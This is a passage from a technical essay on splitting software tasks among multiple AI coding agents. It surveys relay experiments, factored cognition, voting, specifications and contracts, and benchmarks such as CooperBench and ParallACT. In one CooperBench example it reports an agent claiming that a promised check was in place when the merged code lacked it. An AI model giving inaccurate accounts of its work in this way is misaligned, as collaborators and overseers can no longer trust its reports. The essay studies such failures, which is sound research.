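Shlegeris also suggested a direct test with people. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how 103 volunteer programmers tried it between September and November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require insight and working code. One problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, and then a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over.

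The volunteers started 40 problems, put in 48 hours altogether and solved four. These totals make the result look worse than it was, because each problem got only 72 minutes on average, or about seven turns, and 15 never got past five players. A player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for a problem, so many chains ended before even a single programmer would reliably have finished. Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay. Goldhaber later added that the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software could be to blame.

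The longest chain had 41 players, or nearly seven hours of work, and failed at least partly because one wrong line set the first digit of a number to "False". Nobody corrected the line because finding it required understanding both the problem and the code, and each player had only ten minutes. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job. In one problem about prime numbers, for example, the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which takes about ten minutes and requires no knowledge of the rest of the problem.

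A language model reads ten pages in seconds, so an agent would not lose its turn that way. The equivalent problem for an agent is a repository too large to reread in every session. The wrong line is the more worrying precedent, because an agent, however fast it reads, has no particular reason to doubt inherited code that runs and looks reasonable.

The trials were also a loose test of factored cognition, because every player could see the full problem and all the earlier notes, and nobody planned the division in advance. The trials resembled a series of coding sessions more than an orchestrator with subagents. In 2019 Ought moved to software called Mosaic, in which each person saw only one subtask in a tree.

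### Finding the division may be most of the work

Critics of factored cognition object that it skips the hard part, which is choosing the subproblems. Choosing them well depends on knowing how they interact, and that is often something a coordinator would learn by doing the work. A coordinator who sees only summaries will divide the task in the wrong places, and understanding the task well enough to divide it properly means having already done much of the work.

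A request to let users restore deleted accounts can involve decisions that affect the database change, the new button and the confirmation email, even though these look like separate tasks. Suppose that deleting an account frees its username for someone else and erases the stored payment card. Somebody must then decide what happens when two people have a claim to the same username, and whether a restored subscription is active when there is no card to charge. The agents working on the database, web page and email all need the same answers. Usernames and cards aren't in the request, so an orchestrator that divides the work before reading the account code will leave them out of all three briefs.

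Christiano and colleagues partly answer this by saying that H can eventually delegate the search for useful subquestions as well. The orchestrator could first ask a subagent what else in the program depends on deletion being permanent, and divide the work only after getting the reply. A capable model might well think to ask this. But the difficulty remains, because the orchestrator must still ask the right question about something it has not yet seen.

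They also point out that organisations often achieve far more than individuals do, and that copies of a model should cooperate more easily than people because they have no office politics or competing interests. That is true, but a shared goal does not supply missing information. The agents in the invoice experiment described earlier all had the same goal, but they still failed because they did not agree on when to round the total.

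For software, a better reply is that the planner need not have a small context. HCH restricts everyone, including the person at the top, because it aims to scale up short pieces of human work. A coding orchestrator can instead read the account code, settle the question of usernames and only then write the briefs. This reply accepts the critics' point about where the effort goes. It no longer works when a program is too big for one context to understand even in outline. The orchestrator then has to rely on existing module boundaries and co-change history to find the connections.

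### A million moves, and 195 that failed

Meyerson and colleagues report the most impressive result for extreme division. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that tried to write out a whole solution at once had been failing at around six or seven disks. Meyerson and colleagues completed the 20-disk puzzle without an error by giving each move to a separate call of gpt-4.1-mini. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position.

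Voting made this possible. For each move, the system kept asking for answers until one was ahead of every other by *k* votes. It threw away answers that were overlong or badly formatted, because these tended to come from confused reasoning. If a single call is right with probability *p*, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the chances are

one move correct = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)^*k*)

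all *s* moves correct = (one move correct)^*s*

If a call is wrong once in a thousand times, accepting the first answer (*k* = 1) leaves practically no chance of a million correct moves. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three.

The arithmetic relies on conditions that the puzzle meets unusually well. The positions of 20 disks on three pegs fit in a short list, which contains everything the next worker could need. Votes are easy to count because correct answers are identical, whereas two correct versions of a function rarely match line for line. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model judge whether two answers are equivalent. The puzzle also came with a strategy and a division into moves. Meyerson and colleagues call finding a good division automatically an open question, and report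 promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where some agents propose ways to split a problem and others vote on the proposals.

Software has no equivalent to the list of disks, because a worker can receive an accurate copy of every file and still lack the reasons behind the code.

The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, and Pushkin and Abbé found a puzzle where they are not. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of coloured pieces swap places along a line. With 13 pieces in each block, the solution takes only 195 moves, but o4-mini never completed it with one call per move, even with voting. It got most moves right almost every time but a few wrong more than half the time, so extra votes reinforced those mistakes. Length does not explain the failures, since GPT-5.2 with voting failed every run with 15 pieces in each block but solved 96% of the runs with 16.

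Their remedy was to give workers a little more context. When votes on a move disagreed, the model had to write out the next eight moves, starting sometimes from the current position and sometimes from the one before. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model can notice and correct. With this change, o4-mini solved 76% of the 13-piece runs. The comparable step for coding agents would be to show the agent writing a function some of the code that will call it. Different models also struggled with largely different moves, so a reviewer running on a different model may catch errors that a second copy of the same model would repeat.

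A short program could print the entire solution to either puzzle, and Pushkin and Abbé cite work in which the models that failed to list the moves wrote such a program correctly. The puzzles measure how reliably models carry out a plan, but much of the difficulty in software is in making the plan.

### Cognition and Anthropic

Two companies that build agents took apparently opposite positions on dividing tasks among agents in 2025. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published an essay titled "Don't Build Multi-Agents". *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with its co-founder Walden Yan, explains the reasoning with an example. An orchestrator has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. Although neither subagent disobeys its instructions, one makes a background and pipes that look like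 a Mario game, and the other makes a bird that belongs in some other game.

One more sentence about the art style would have prevented this mismatch, so the example is weaker than Yan's argument, which is that an agent makes decisions in nearly everything it does, mostly without stating them. Yan would therefore give each subagent the orchestrator's full history, including the files it read and the questions it asked. Even then, two subagents running at the same time can't see each other's new decisions, so they may choose different libraries or write the same code twice. Yan considers it more reliable to start the second after the first has finished and give it a full record of the first one's work. That record eventually outgrows the context window, so Cognition trained a model to condense it.

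Anthropic, meanwhile, was promoting a multi-agent system. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a lead agent that plans an inquiry and then starts several subagents to search in parallel, which is meant to be faster and more thorough than using a single agent.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about writing code and the other about searching. A lead agent can compare contradictory facts from two searchers before it writes anything, but when two programmers make contradictory choices, each has already built code on their own. Yan accepted subagents that only read, and said that Claude Code and a similar tool, OpenCode, carefully limited their subagents to reading. Even read-only subagents carry some risk because, according to the write-up, they may return conflicting information that the main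 agent then has to sort out without having seen what they saw.

Developers have since moved towards dividing work more. By July 2026, Garg had several Claude Code subagents editing one repository at once. Claude Code's forks get the full history, as Yan wanted, though they still can't see one another's later decisions. The podcast Latent Space, introducing a 2026 interview with Yan, said the mood had shifted in less than a year from avoiding multi-agent systems to recommending ways to build them. It also reported that Devin's share of the commits in Cognition's own repositories had risen from 16% to 80%. The increase reflects how far the company trusts its agent, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because many copies of Devin that each handle one request from start to finish would raise the figure just as much as a team that splits every request.

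### A test for when to divide

Whether to divide a job depends less on its size than on how much work on one part requires knowledge of the others. An orchestrator can assess this by answering four questions before it starts any subagents.

1. Would the job fit in one context with room to spare? If so, a division mainly saves time, and one agent is the safer choice unless the time matters.
2. Can the orchestrator write down, now, every decision that two of the parts share? If some of those decisions will only come up during the work, one agent should carry on until it has made them, and then hand out what is left.
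3. Is each brief much shorter than the understanding it replaces? Garg's rule is that tasks which need the same mental model of the code should usually stay together, even if they involve different files.
4. Can someone check each part, against more than its own tests, before other work builds on it? In the relay, nobody managed to check the wrong line, and dozens of turns went into code that could not give the right answer.

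Read-only jobs can pass more easily because their results return to one context before anyone acts on them. Translating a finished program's error messages into French passes all four questions if every agent has the same glossary. Restoring deleted accounts fails the second question until someone decides what happens to usernames and payment cards.

The third question matters because adding agents can shorten only the work that comes after understanding the code. As a rough example, suppose an agent needs 20 minutes to understand some code and 60 to change it. An orchestrator could spend the same 20 minutes and then start four subagents, which each take 10 minutes to relearn what they need and 15 to make their share of the changes. If combining the results takes another 10 minutes, the job takes 55 minutes instead of 80 but uses 130 minutes of agent time. Now suppose that understanding and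 changing the code take 40 minutes each, and that each subagent again has to relearn half of what the orchestrator knows. The divided job then takes 80 minutes, the same as the undivided one, and uses more than twice as much agent time.

The second question is the hardest to answer, because an orchestrator can't easily list the decisions it has failed to notice. A quick check, suggested by voting, is to give the same brief to two fresh contexts and ask each to describe, without writing any code, the functions and data formats it would create. Wherever the descriptions differ, the brief has left a decision open. Even where they agree, a decision may still be open, because copies of one model may make the same guess from the same brief, while the agent writing the neighbouring part, from a different brief, guesses something else.

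## Writing the specification that separate agents share

An orchestrator can prevent such mismatched guesses by making the decision itself and writing it in a *specification*, a description of what the code must do. It then gives the specification to every agent whose work depends on that decision. The specification should cover what each function returns as well as its name and inputs, because both agents in the lookup example had the name and inputs right but still disagreed about what the function returned.

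### What the specification has to settle

The specification starts with signatures, which give each function's name, inputs and return type. It also has to define any data structure that more than one agent uses, including what each record contains.

Units are easy to forget because the code looks much the same in any unit. In a test scenario from *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), one agent changes an invoice's amount from dollars to a whole number of cents, while another, still working from the old agreement, writes code to compute a total. The first agent also renames the field, which makes the mismatch easier to notice. If it had kept the old name, the total would simply have been a hundred times too large.

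Incompletely specified error behavior causes similar trouble. In an example from *SpecFirst* (2026), a specification required an error on invalid input but left out the exit code (the number a program returns when it stops) and where the message should go. The program returned 1 and wrote the message to the error stream, but the test required 2 and a message in the normal output.

The last item is *invariants*, properties that must hold before and after every operation. For example, a transfer between two bank accounts must never change their combined balance.

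*Design by contract* is an established way to write all this down. *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026) traces it to the programming language Eiffel. Each function has *preconditions*, which must be true before it runs, and *postconditions*, which must be true afterwards. The caller is responsible for the preconditions and the function's author for the postconditions, so when something breaks, the contract determines which agent has to fix it. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to the agents themselves, listing the documents or code that each role must receive and produce. Such contracts help with hand-offs but don't describe the functions through which two pieces of code connect.

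The following weak specification, shortened from an example in *The Specification Gap*, describes a class (a group of functions, called methods, that share some data).

```python
class AssessmentSystem:
    def add_student(self, name, grade, major): ...
    def get_gpa(self, name): ...
    def add_course_score(self, name, course, score): ...
```

An agent can't tell from this how the class stores students, whether a grade point average runs to 4 or to 100, or what happens when a name is unknown. An adequate version might look like this.

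```python
class AssessmentSystem:
    """self.students maps each name to one record, for example
         {"Ana": {"name": "Ana", "grade": 3, "major": "SE",
                  "courses": {"math": 94}}}
    Always true: a record's key equals its "name", and every
    score is a number from 0 to 100."""

    def add_student(self, name, grade, major):
        """Before: name is not in self.students, else ValueError.
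        After: self.students[name] exists, with no courses."""

    def get_gpa(self, name):
        """Returns the mean score, from 0 to 100, unrounded.
        Returns None if the name is unknown or has no scores."""

    def add_course_score(self, name, course, score):
        """Before: name is in self.students, else KeyError;
                   0 <= score <= 100, else ValueError.
        After: self.students[name]["courses"][course] == score."""
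```

A program can check several of these conditions. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) writes preconditions and postconditions as Python `assert` statements, which raise an error if a condition is false. The adequate version is long partly because it assumes different agents will write methods of the same class, so it has to expose how the class stores its data. If one agent wrote the whole class, the storage could stay hidden, as Parnas recommended.

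### Removing detail from 51 classes

*The Specification Gap*, by Camilo Chacón Sartori, measures how much such detail matters. It uses 51 Python classes from ClassEval, a set of programming tasks that come with tests. Each class has at least three methods. Chacón Sartori wrote four specifications for each:

1. full descriptions of every method, including the data structures, unusual cases and worked examples
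2. the same descriptions without the examples
3. short descriptions that no longer name the data structures ("Publish positions" instead of an instruction to add to the `job_listings` list)
4. signatures only

One agent wrote the whole class from each version and could see the constructor, the method that sets up the class's data. Then two agents split the class, writing alternate methods without seeing the constructor. Chacón Sartori told one to store everything in lists and the other to use dictionaries, and a script joined their methods unchanged into one class. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and the figures are the average share of tests passed.

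| Specification | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions, no examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Short descriptions | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Signatures only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

Detail helped the lone agent about as much as it helped the pair. Both lost about 33 percentage points between the top row and the bottom, and the gap between them stayed near 30 points throughout. If poor specifications were the only reason the pair did worse, the gap should have shrunk as the specifications improved.

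Removing the examples lowered the pair's score the most, by 15 points. The next step, removing the names of the data structures, lowered it by 6.5. With the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, the same two steps lowered the score by 24 and 5 points. An example of the stored data, like Ana's record above, may therefore do more to keep two agents' work compatible than a sentence naming the structure. But the experiment removed details in one fixed order, so it can't show how much an example would add to bare signatures.

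### Independent choice and hidden information

The lone agent had two advantages in this comparison, because it made every decision itself and could see the constructor. To separate their effects, Chacón Sartori ran both arrangements on 50 tasks, with the constructor visible and with it hidden. The results are averages over the four levels of detail.

| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
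|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

Dividing the work lowered scores by 15.7 points when everyone could see the constructor and by 19.8 when nobody could. Hiding the constructor lowered the lone agent's score by 11.2 points and the pair's by about 15. The larger problem was therefore that the agents made choices independently, and showing both the same starting code removed only part of the loss. A constructor containing `self.students = {}` establishes that the students are stored in a dictionary, but not what a student's record contains.

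The experiment can't show that the gap is independent of the imposed preferences, because every pair of agents had opposing instructions. Chacón Sartori argues that the remaining 15.7 points show this, but those preferences were still in force. Both agents were told to keep the constructor exactly as provided, but one was still told to store collections as lists. The 16 to 20 points therefore measure the loss from independent choices by agents with opposing instructions.

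### A detector and a merging agent

Chacón Sartori also built a program that compares the two agents' drafts before anyone combines them. It examines the structure of the code without running it or calling a model, and reports conflicts such as a field that starts as a list in one draft and a dictionary in the other. A task counted as failed if the combined class passed fewer than half its tests. With signatures only, 29 of the 30 tasks that the program flagged failed, a precision of 97%. With full descriptions, 10 of the 23 flagged tasks failed.

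The 97% is less impressive than it looks because 43 of the 51 tasks failed with signatures only, so flagging tasks at random would have been right 84% of the time. The detector also missed 14 of those 43 failures. For instance, it can't detect when two agents both use dictionaries but name the keys differently.

The recovery experiment then tested what helps once the drafts conflict. On 53 tasks, two agents with opposing preferences each wrote half of a class from signatures alone. A third agent, the merger, had to combine both drafts into one working class. Different mergers were also given the full specification, the conflict report, both, or neither.

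| The merger's specification | No conflict report | Conflict report |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures only | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| Full specification | 88.9% | 82.3% |

The report didn't help the merger when it had only the signatures, and may have hurt when it had the full specification. For the `AssessmentSystem` class, the merger passed 14 of 31 tests with only the signatures and 2 with the report added. Knowing that one draft uses a list and the other a dictionary isn't enough to determine which one the tests require.

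The 88.9% is close to the 88.3% that one agent achieved with the full specification and no drafts. Chacón Sartori interprets this as recovery, but a merger with the full specification is in almost the same position as an agent writing the class from scratch. Mergers with only signatures passed 52.7% of tests, close to the 55.8% for one agent with signatures in the main experiment. At both levels, the merger did about as well as one agent with the same specification, so the drafts seem to have contributed very little.

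The printed drafts for `AssessmentSystem` had little worth saving. The class is named `Unknown` in both, and in one, `add_student` takes a student ID and a name instead of the name, grade and major given in the signature. Wrong names may also explain why joining the drafts mechanically scored 0.0% in the recovery experiment but 24.6% in the main one, although the procedure should have been nearly the same.

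A better test would measure how much of each draft survives in the merged class. The experiment shows that the full specification holds enough information for one agent that sees everything, but not that the specification can repair divided work. The method uses three agents to get the result of one on a small class, and it is of no use for a program too large for one merging agent to hold in context.

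### How far the thirty points carry over

The imposed preferences probably inflate the gap, since copies of one model may well choose the same structure on their own. In about 14% of the tasks with full descriptions, the pair beat the lone agent, which Chacón Sartori attributes to an imposed structure that happened to match what the tests expected. Joining the code mechanically probably inflates the gap too, because most orchestrators would run the combined code and fix at least the obvious crashes.

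The division was also close to the worst possible, because assigning alternate methods to two agents means that both write code that depends on the same class's data. Few people would divide a class of a few methods at all. Newer models have also long since surpassed Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5.

The large loss disappears with newer models and a more natural division of the work. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had OpenAI's Codex rebuild 30 randomly chosen programs, with and without permission to use subagents. The main agent decided how to divide the work and integrated the results. With three successive models, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, the versions with subagents passed 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests, at about three times the cost.

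Missing agreements still caused failures. In a separate run that rebuilt the programming language Lua, the main agent kept the core and assigned each of the nine standard libraries to a separate subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's call stack, its record of which functions are currently running, and no agent provided it. Of the 76 tests that only the single-agent version passed, 69 depended on that missing interface. Each arrangement was run only once, but the result shows how a division that looks natural can leave out a connection. Unlike the agents in Chacón Sartori's experiment, whose preferences made them disagree about a decision both knew they were making, no agent here decided how the libraries would access the call stack.

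### Agreeing on interfaces before writing code

Several systems now have agents write the interfaces before the code. An early one, described in *Contract-Coding* (Lin, Zhao and Shi, 2026), ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. When the researchers removed the shared contract, success on a small airplane game fell from 100% to 65%. Much of the drop came from agents forgetting required parts, only 82% of which existed without the contract, so the contract was useful as a checklist as well as an agreement.

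The contract could also be incomplete. The agent writing the collision code for the same game assumed that a player had a width and a height, but the agent writing the player code followed the contract, which listed only a position and health. A reviewing agent treated this as an error in the contract, added the two fields and sent the player code back for correction.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, made the software that runs the agents enforce the contracts. Their system works as follows:

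1. A leader plans the modules and assigns each one to a single worker.
2. The worker records each module's interface: names, how to call them and the structure of the results.
3. The software turns the record into *stubs*, placeholder files with the right names and signatures but no working code, so that other workers can write code against them immediately.
4. When a worker submits a module, a checker compares it with the record and rejects provable mismatches.
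5. If an interface changes, the software notifies the workers who depend on it and won't let them finish until they have read the new version.

In one set of runs, the checker found a violation in at least one submission in 54% of tasks, and in 62% of tasks an interface changed after other workers already depended on it. So agents often depart from an agreed interface, and the agreement itself often has to change. The checker compares names, signatures and types without running the code, so it would accept a function that returns cents where the caller expects dollars, because both are numbers.

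Xue and colleagues tested this with three workers on tasks that required building a whole repository. With Claude Opus 4.8, the team with contracts passed 68% of tests on one benchmark and 70% on another, compared with 65% and 71% for a single agent. These differences are within the variation between runs. A team with the same plan but ordinary messages in place of contracts passed 51% and 52%. Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, the contract team scored 52% and the single agent 47%.

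The system also shares facts that workers discover about the code, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the contracts. The researchers measured that effect separately only for token use, which the contracts cut by 13%. Even so, the comparison with Opus 4.8 suggests that a team with enforced interfaces can roughly match one agent, which Chacón Sartori's pairs could not do at any level of detail.

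*CodeTeam* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts more effort into the initial plan. Several "architect" agents write competing designs, and another agent picks one and turns it into a contract covering interfaces, file ownership and permitted dependencies. With the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, the system passed 48% of tests, five percentage points more than an older method that also plans before coding. None of its 520 attempts passed every test. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the contract mainly made the files and modules resemble the original program's. Updating interface summaries during the work and making repairs after testing raised the pass rate more.

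### How much detail, and in what form

*Skeleton Coding* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of writing a specification, using GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models. Some versions described only the program's outward behavior, in prose or as tests. Others described its structure, in a prose design document or as a *skeleton*, a set of modules and function signatures with comments. Skeletons could also include contracts for each function and invariants for the whole program.

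The best structural specifications raised the share of tests passed from 29% to 74% on one benchmark and from 72% to 89% on another, while specifications of behavior added at most 9.4 points. Skeletons also scored higher than prose. Adding more architecture to a design document made the input four to seven times as long, but it still scored below the best skeleton. Adding correct but excessive contracts to that skeleton lowered scores, especially for smaller models.

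These gains come partly from the experimental method, because the researchers derived each skeleton from the finished program. This gave the agent a design already known to work, which an orchestrator planning a new program doesn't have. A single agent also wrote each program, so the experiment supports code-like specifications in general but didn't test whether they help separate agents agree.

Golatkar and colleagues do make a theoretical case for dividing work. If every function has complete preconditions and postconditions, and those together guarantee the behavior of the whole program, then separate agents can write the functions in parallel without any risk of conflict. Checking also becomes much cheaper. If an agent writes a component correctly with probability α, then

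expected attempts, checking the whole program = (1 ÷ α₁) × (1 ÷ α₂) × …

expected attempts, checking each component = (1 ÷ α₁) + (1 ÷ α₂) + …

An agent that gets each of ten components right half the time would need 1,024 attempts on average if it could check only the whole program. If it could check each component separately, it would need an average of 20 component attempts.

This relies on a reliable check. Suppose that a reviewing model accepts every correct component but also accepts a wrong one with probability ε. Then

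chance that an accepted component is right = α ÷ (α + (1 − α) × ε)

If α is one half and ε is one fifth, each accepted component has an 83% chance of being right, but the chance that all ten are right is only about 16%. A better reviewer can lower ε only so far, because even a perfect one will accept a fault that the contract allows, such as code that uses the wrong units when the contract never mentions units.

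### Can agents write the specification themselves?

Agents often fail to notice what a contract has left out. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tested them on real software design proposals whose deficiencies human experts had already identified. Omissions made up 58% of the deficiencies, but on average the agents met only 22.8% of the scoring criteria for omissions, the lowest share for any type. The share was lower still, at 11.1%, for questions of scope, rationale and design decisions. Agents also had trouble fixing the problems they found. Even Claude Opus 5.5, at its highest effort setting, met only 60% of the criteria for revising the deficiencies it had correctly identified.

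An orchestrator that writes a contract before the code exists is therefore likely to leave gaps, and more formal wording will not reveal them. Before work starts, the orchestrator can ask an agent whose code will depend on the contract to review it, since the author of the collision code was the one who needed the width and height. The orchestrator also needs a way to change the contract once work is under way.

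Many failures occur even when the specification is good. *SpecFirst* traced 50 failed tests to their causes and found that 40% came from specifications that were incomplete, imprecise or wrong. In 52%, the specification was correct but the agent's code didn't follow it. Li and colleagues found incomplete briefs in only 23 of 804 instances of failure, but their runs had strict time limits, and agents that run out of time have less chance to discover that their parts don't fit.

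## Running agents at the same time: what awareness and messages achieve

A specification never settles everything, so agents working at the same time will face decisions it leaves open. Human programmers ask each other about these. Coding agents can do the same when their tools let them send messages, and several experiments in 2026 measured how much this helps. Messages help agents avoid conflicting edits to files, but they do much less to make the agents' code work together.

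### Two agents with one feature each

The largest of these experiments, *CooperBench*, dates from January 2026. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents each add one feature to the same version of an open-source library, such as the image library Pillow or the template engine Jinja. Eight of the researchers wrote the features, starting from real pull requests, and added tests and reference solutions. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the two in each task can coexist in one program. But they overlap by design, and in 77% of the tasks the two reference solutions conflict.

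Each agent works in a separate copy of the repository and sees only its own feature's description. It can't see the other agent's files, but it can send messages, which appear in the other agent's next prompt. When both have finished, a script merges their changes with git, using a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

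GPT-5 completed 315 of the tasks when one agent handled both features and 183 when two agents handled one each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 307 and 168. Pairs of these then-leading models succeeded on little more than a quarter of the tasks, just over half the single agent's rate. MiniMax-M2, a weaker coding model, lost a larger share of its successes, falling from 236 to 91.

Difficult code does not explain these losses. The conference version of *CooperBench*, from October, reports that the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone. Pairs of human developers solved nine in ten of the tasks under the same limits on coordination, while the agents solved three in ten. So these tasks could be divided successfully, but the agents handled the division badly.

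The performance gap between one agent and two was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. The researchers explain the smaller gap on easy tasks by saying that agents have effort to spare for coordination when the programming is easy. On the hardest tasks, the gap is small partly because of how the researchers measured difficulty. They ranked tasks by how often single agents failed them, and a pair can't do much worse than an agent that nearly always fails.

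On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that fall is expected if each extra agent brings an extra feature, because more features have to work. If two independent features both work 68.6% of the time, each works about 83% of the time, so three would all work 57% of the time and four 47%. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that coordination also gets harder as the group grows, but the test was small.

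### Where to edit and what to build

To measure the effect of messages, the researchers repeated the test without them. GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 27.9% of tasks either way, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs succeeded on 25.9% with messages and 27.3% without. None of the five models showed a significant difference, although the agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messaging, divided about evenly between plans, questions and progress updates.

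The messages did reduce textual conflicts. With only git's ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs passed 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. The advantage disappeared after two further, more forgiving steps, one that kept both sides' lines wherever they clashed and one that used the small model. A later step could therefore have resolved many of the conflicts that the agents worked to avoid.

Pairs that avoided conflicts tended to be specific about locations, mentioning line numbers 33 times on average, compared with 23 for pairs that ran into conflicts. When an agent opened with a plan, the conflict rate was 29%, compared with 52% otherwise. The researchers call agreement on who edits which lines *spatial coordination*. A working program also needs *semantic coordination*, or agreement on what the code should do, but the agents neglected it.

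One failed pair was extending Jinja's `groupby` filter, which groups items by an attribute, such as users by city. One agent had to add a `case_sensitive` option, which decides whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same value. The other had to add an option that reverses the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same function signature, so the agents exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers and whose turn it was to edit them. They never confirmed with each other that `case_sensitive` should be off by default. Their versions of the function were inconsistent, and the combined code failed.

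The experiment's instructions probably encouraged this. The researchers told the agents to prevent merge conflicts, give exact line ranges and "coordinate line-by-line", but did not ask them to agree on names, default values or data formats. They had added much of the wording about merge conflicts after earlier runs failed through overlapping edits, and it seems to have worked for that purpose. The result is therefore weaker evidence about what agents would discuss if asked to settle the interface first.

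### Why agents break their agreements

The researchers read 50 of the failed runs closely and assigned each one a cause:

- *Expectation* (42%): one agent has clearly announced its work, but the other writes code as if that work were not happening.
- *Commitment* (32%): an agent does not do what it promised.
- *Communication* (26%): the agents never exchange the information they need, for instance because one of them leaves a direct question unanswered.

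These percentages stand for 21, 16 and 13 runs, so another sample could easily put them in a different order.

In one example of the commitment problem, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 that would run before anything else in the function. It later reported that the check was in place, but the merged code did not contain it. The other agent couldn't verify this because it couldn't see its partner's files.

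Another pair was adding two steps to an image loader, one to rotate photos according to the camera's data and one to crop them. They agreed that rotation should come first, and both expected a clean merge. Git reported no conflict, but the merged function had no rotation step, and the tests failed because the image's width and height were swapped.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article based on interviews with the researchers, describes two agents that were each adding a new data type. One warned that their work would conflict if its partner added both types. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the other agent's type, and did so. Its version of that type was wrong, and the merge kept it. The article treats this as a social failure that human colleagues would avoid out of respect for each other. A simpler explanation is that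 the partner expected a complete section to merge more easily than half of one. If so, it again put the location of the code ahead of its content.

Mediratta and colleagues cite a more general classification of multi-agent failures by Cemri and colleagues, which lists 14 failure modes under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and the checking of results. The three causes in *CooperBench* all concern misalignment, while the most common failure in Li and colleagues' runs, too many subagents for the time available, concerns design. Which kind is most common depends on the experiment. *CooperBench* gave its agents small features and a fixed division of labor, so there was little to design.

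For a larger count of visible symptoms, *CooperBench* used GPT-5 to label every failed run. It labeled a run a coordination failure only if the conversation contained evidence of one, and an ordinary implementation failure if the evidence was only in the code. The count of coordination failures would therefore leave out cases where two agents silently made incompatible guesses, which is the typical boundary defect.

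### Separating awareness, messages and information

The agents in *CooperBench* always knew that they had a partner. ParallACT, the benchmark that Mediratta and colleagues published in November 2026, also tests pairs of agents that don't know about each other, and adds awareness, messages and knowledge of the partner's task in stages.

Each of its 155 pairs of requests begins with a real issue from SWE-Bench Pro, an established set of programming tasks. The researchers wrote the second request, as if from another developer, for 27 pairs, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the rest. There are 85 contradictory pairs and 70 complementary ones. In addition to filtering out pairs that need no coordination, the researchers confirmed that every pair has a joint solution. For a contradictory pair, a separate solution written with both requests in mind must pass the joint tests. For a complementary pair, the two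 reference solutions must pass the integration test together.

One contradictory pair of requests from Ansible, a tool for managing servers, concerns a function that checks whether a variable name is valid. One request replaces the function's rules with ones that reject non-English letters and reserved words. The other adds an option to accept names with dots, such as `foo.bar`. A joint solution has to apply the new rules to each part of a dotted name. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent with both requests wrote such a solution, but parallel agents running the same model failed in every condition, even when each had its partner's request.

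One pair of complementary requests comes from Vuls, a program that scans for security flaws. The first request makes Vuls recognize a type of network switch and record a hardware name for it. The second uses that name to choose the right label for the device's software. When neither agent knew about the other, the second agent built the hardware name itself, which overlapped with the first agent's work, and the combination failed. When the agents knew about each other, the combination passed, with or without messages.

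Like ParallACT, *CooperBench* deliberately collects tasks that are likely to collide, so scores on both measure how well agents handle collisions, not how often collisions happen in ordinary work.

The table gives the rate of joint success. Costs are in tokens, weighted roughly by price, and 1.00 is the cost of one agent given both requests. Opus 4.8 ran on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. The open-weight columns average three models (Qwen3.8 Flash Next, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash), each run in both Claude Code and Codex on all 155 pairs.

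| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory (cost) | Opus 4.8, complementary (cost) | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% (1.00) | 86% (1.00) | 60% | 72% |
| Orchestrator with two subagents | 58% (1.58) | 77% (1.18) | 46% | 59% |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% (1.17) | 57% (1.14) | 19% | 53% |
| Parallel, aware but no messages | 26% (1.14) | 60% (1.21) | 19% | 58% |
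| Parallel, free messages | 20% (1.42) | 63% (1.43) | 24% | 66% |
| Parallel, messages at checkpoints | 22% (1.63) | 71% (1.43) | 27% | 64% |
| Parallel, messages and the partner's request | 56% (2.74) | 83% (1.31) | 48% | 71% |

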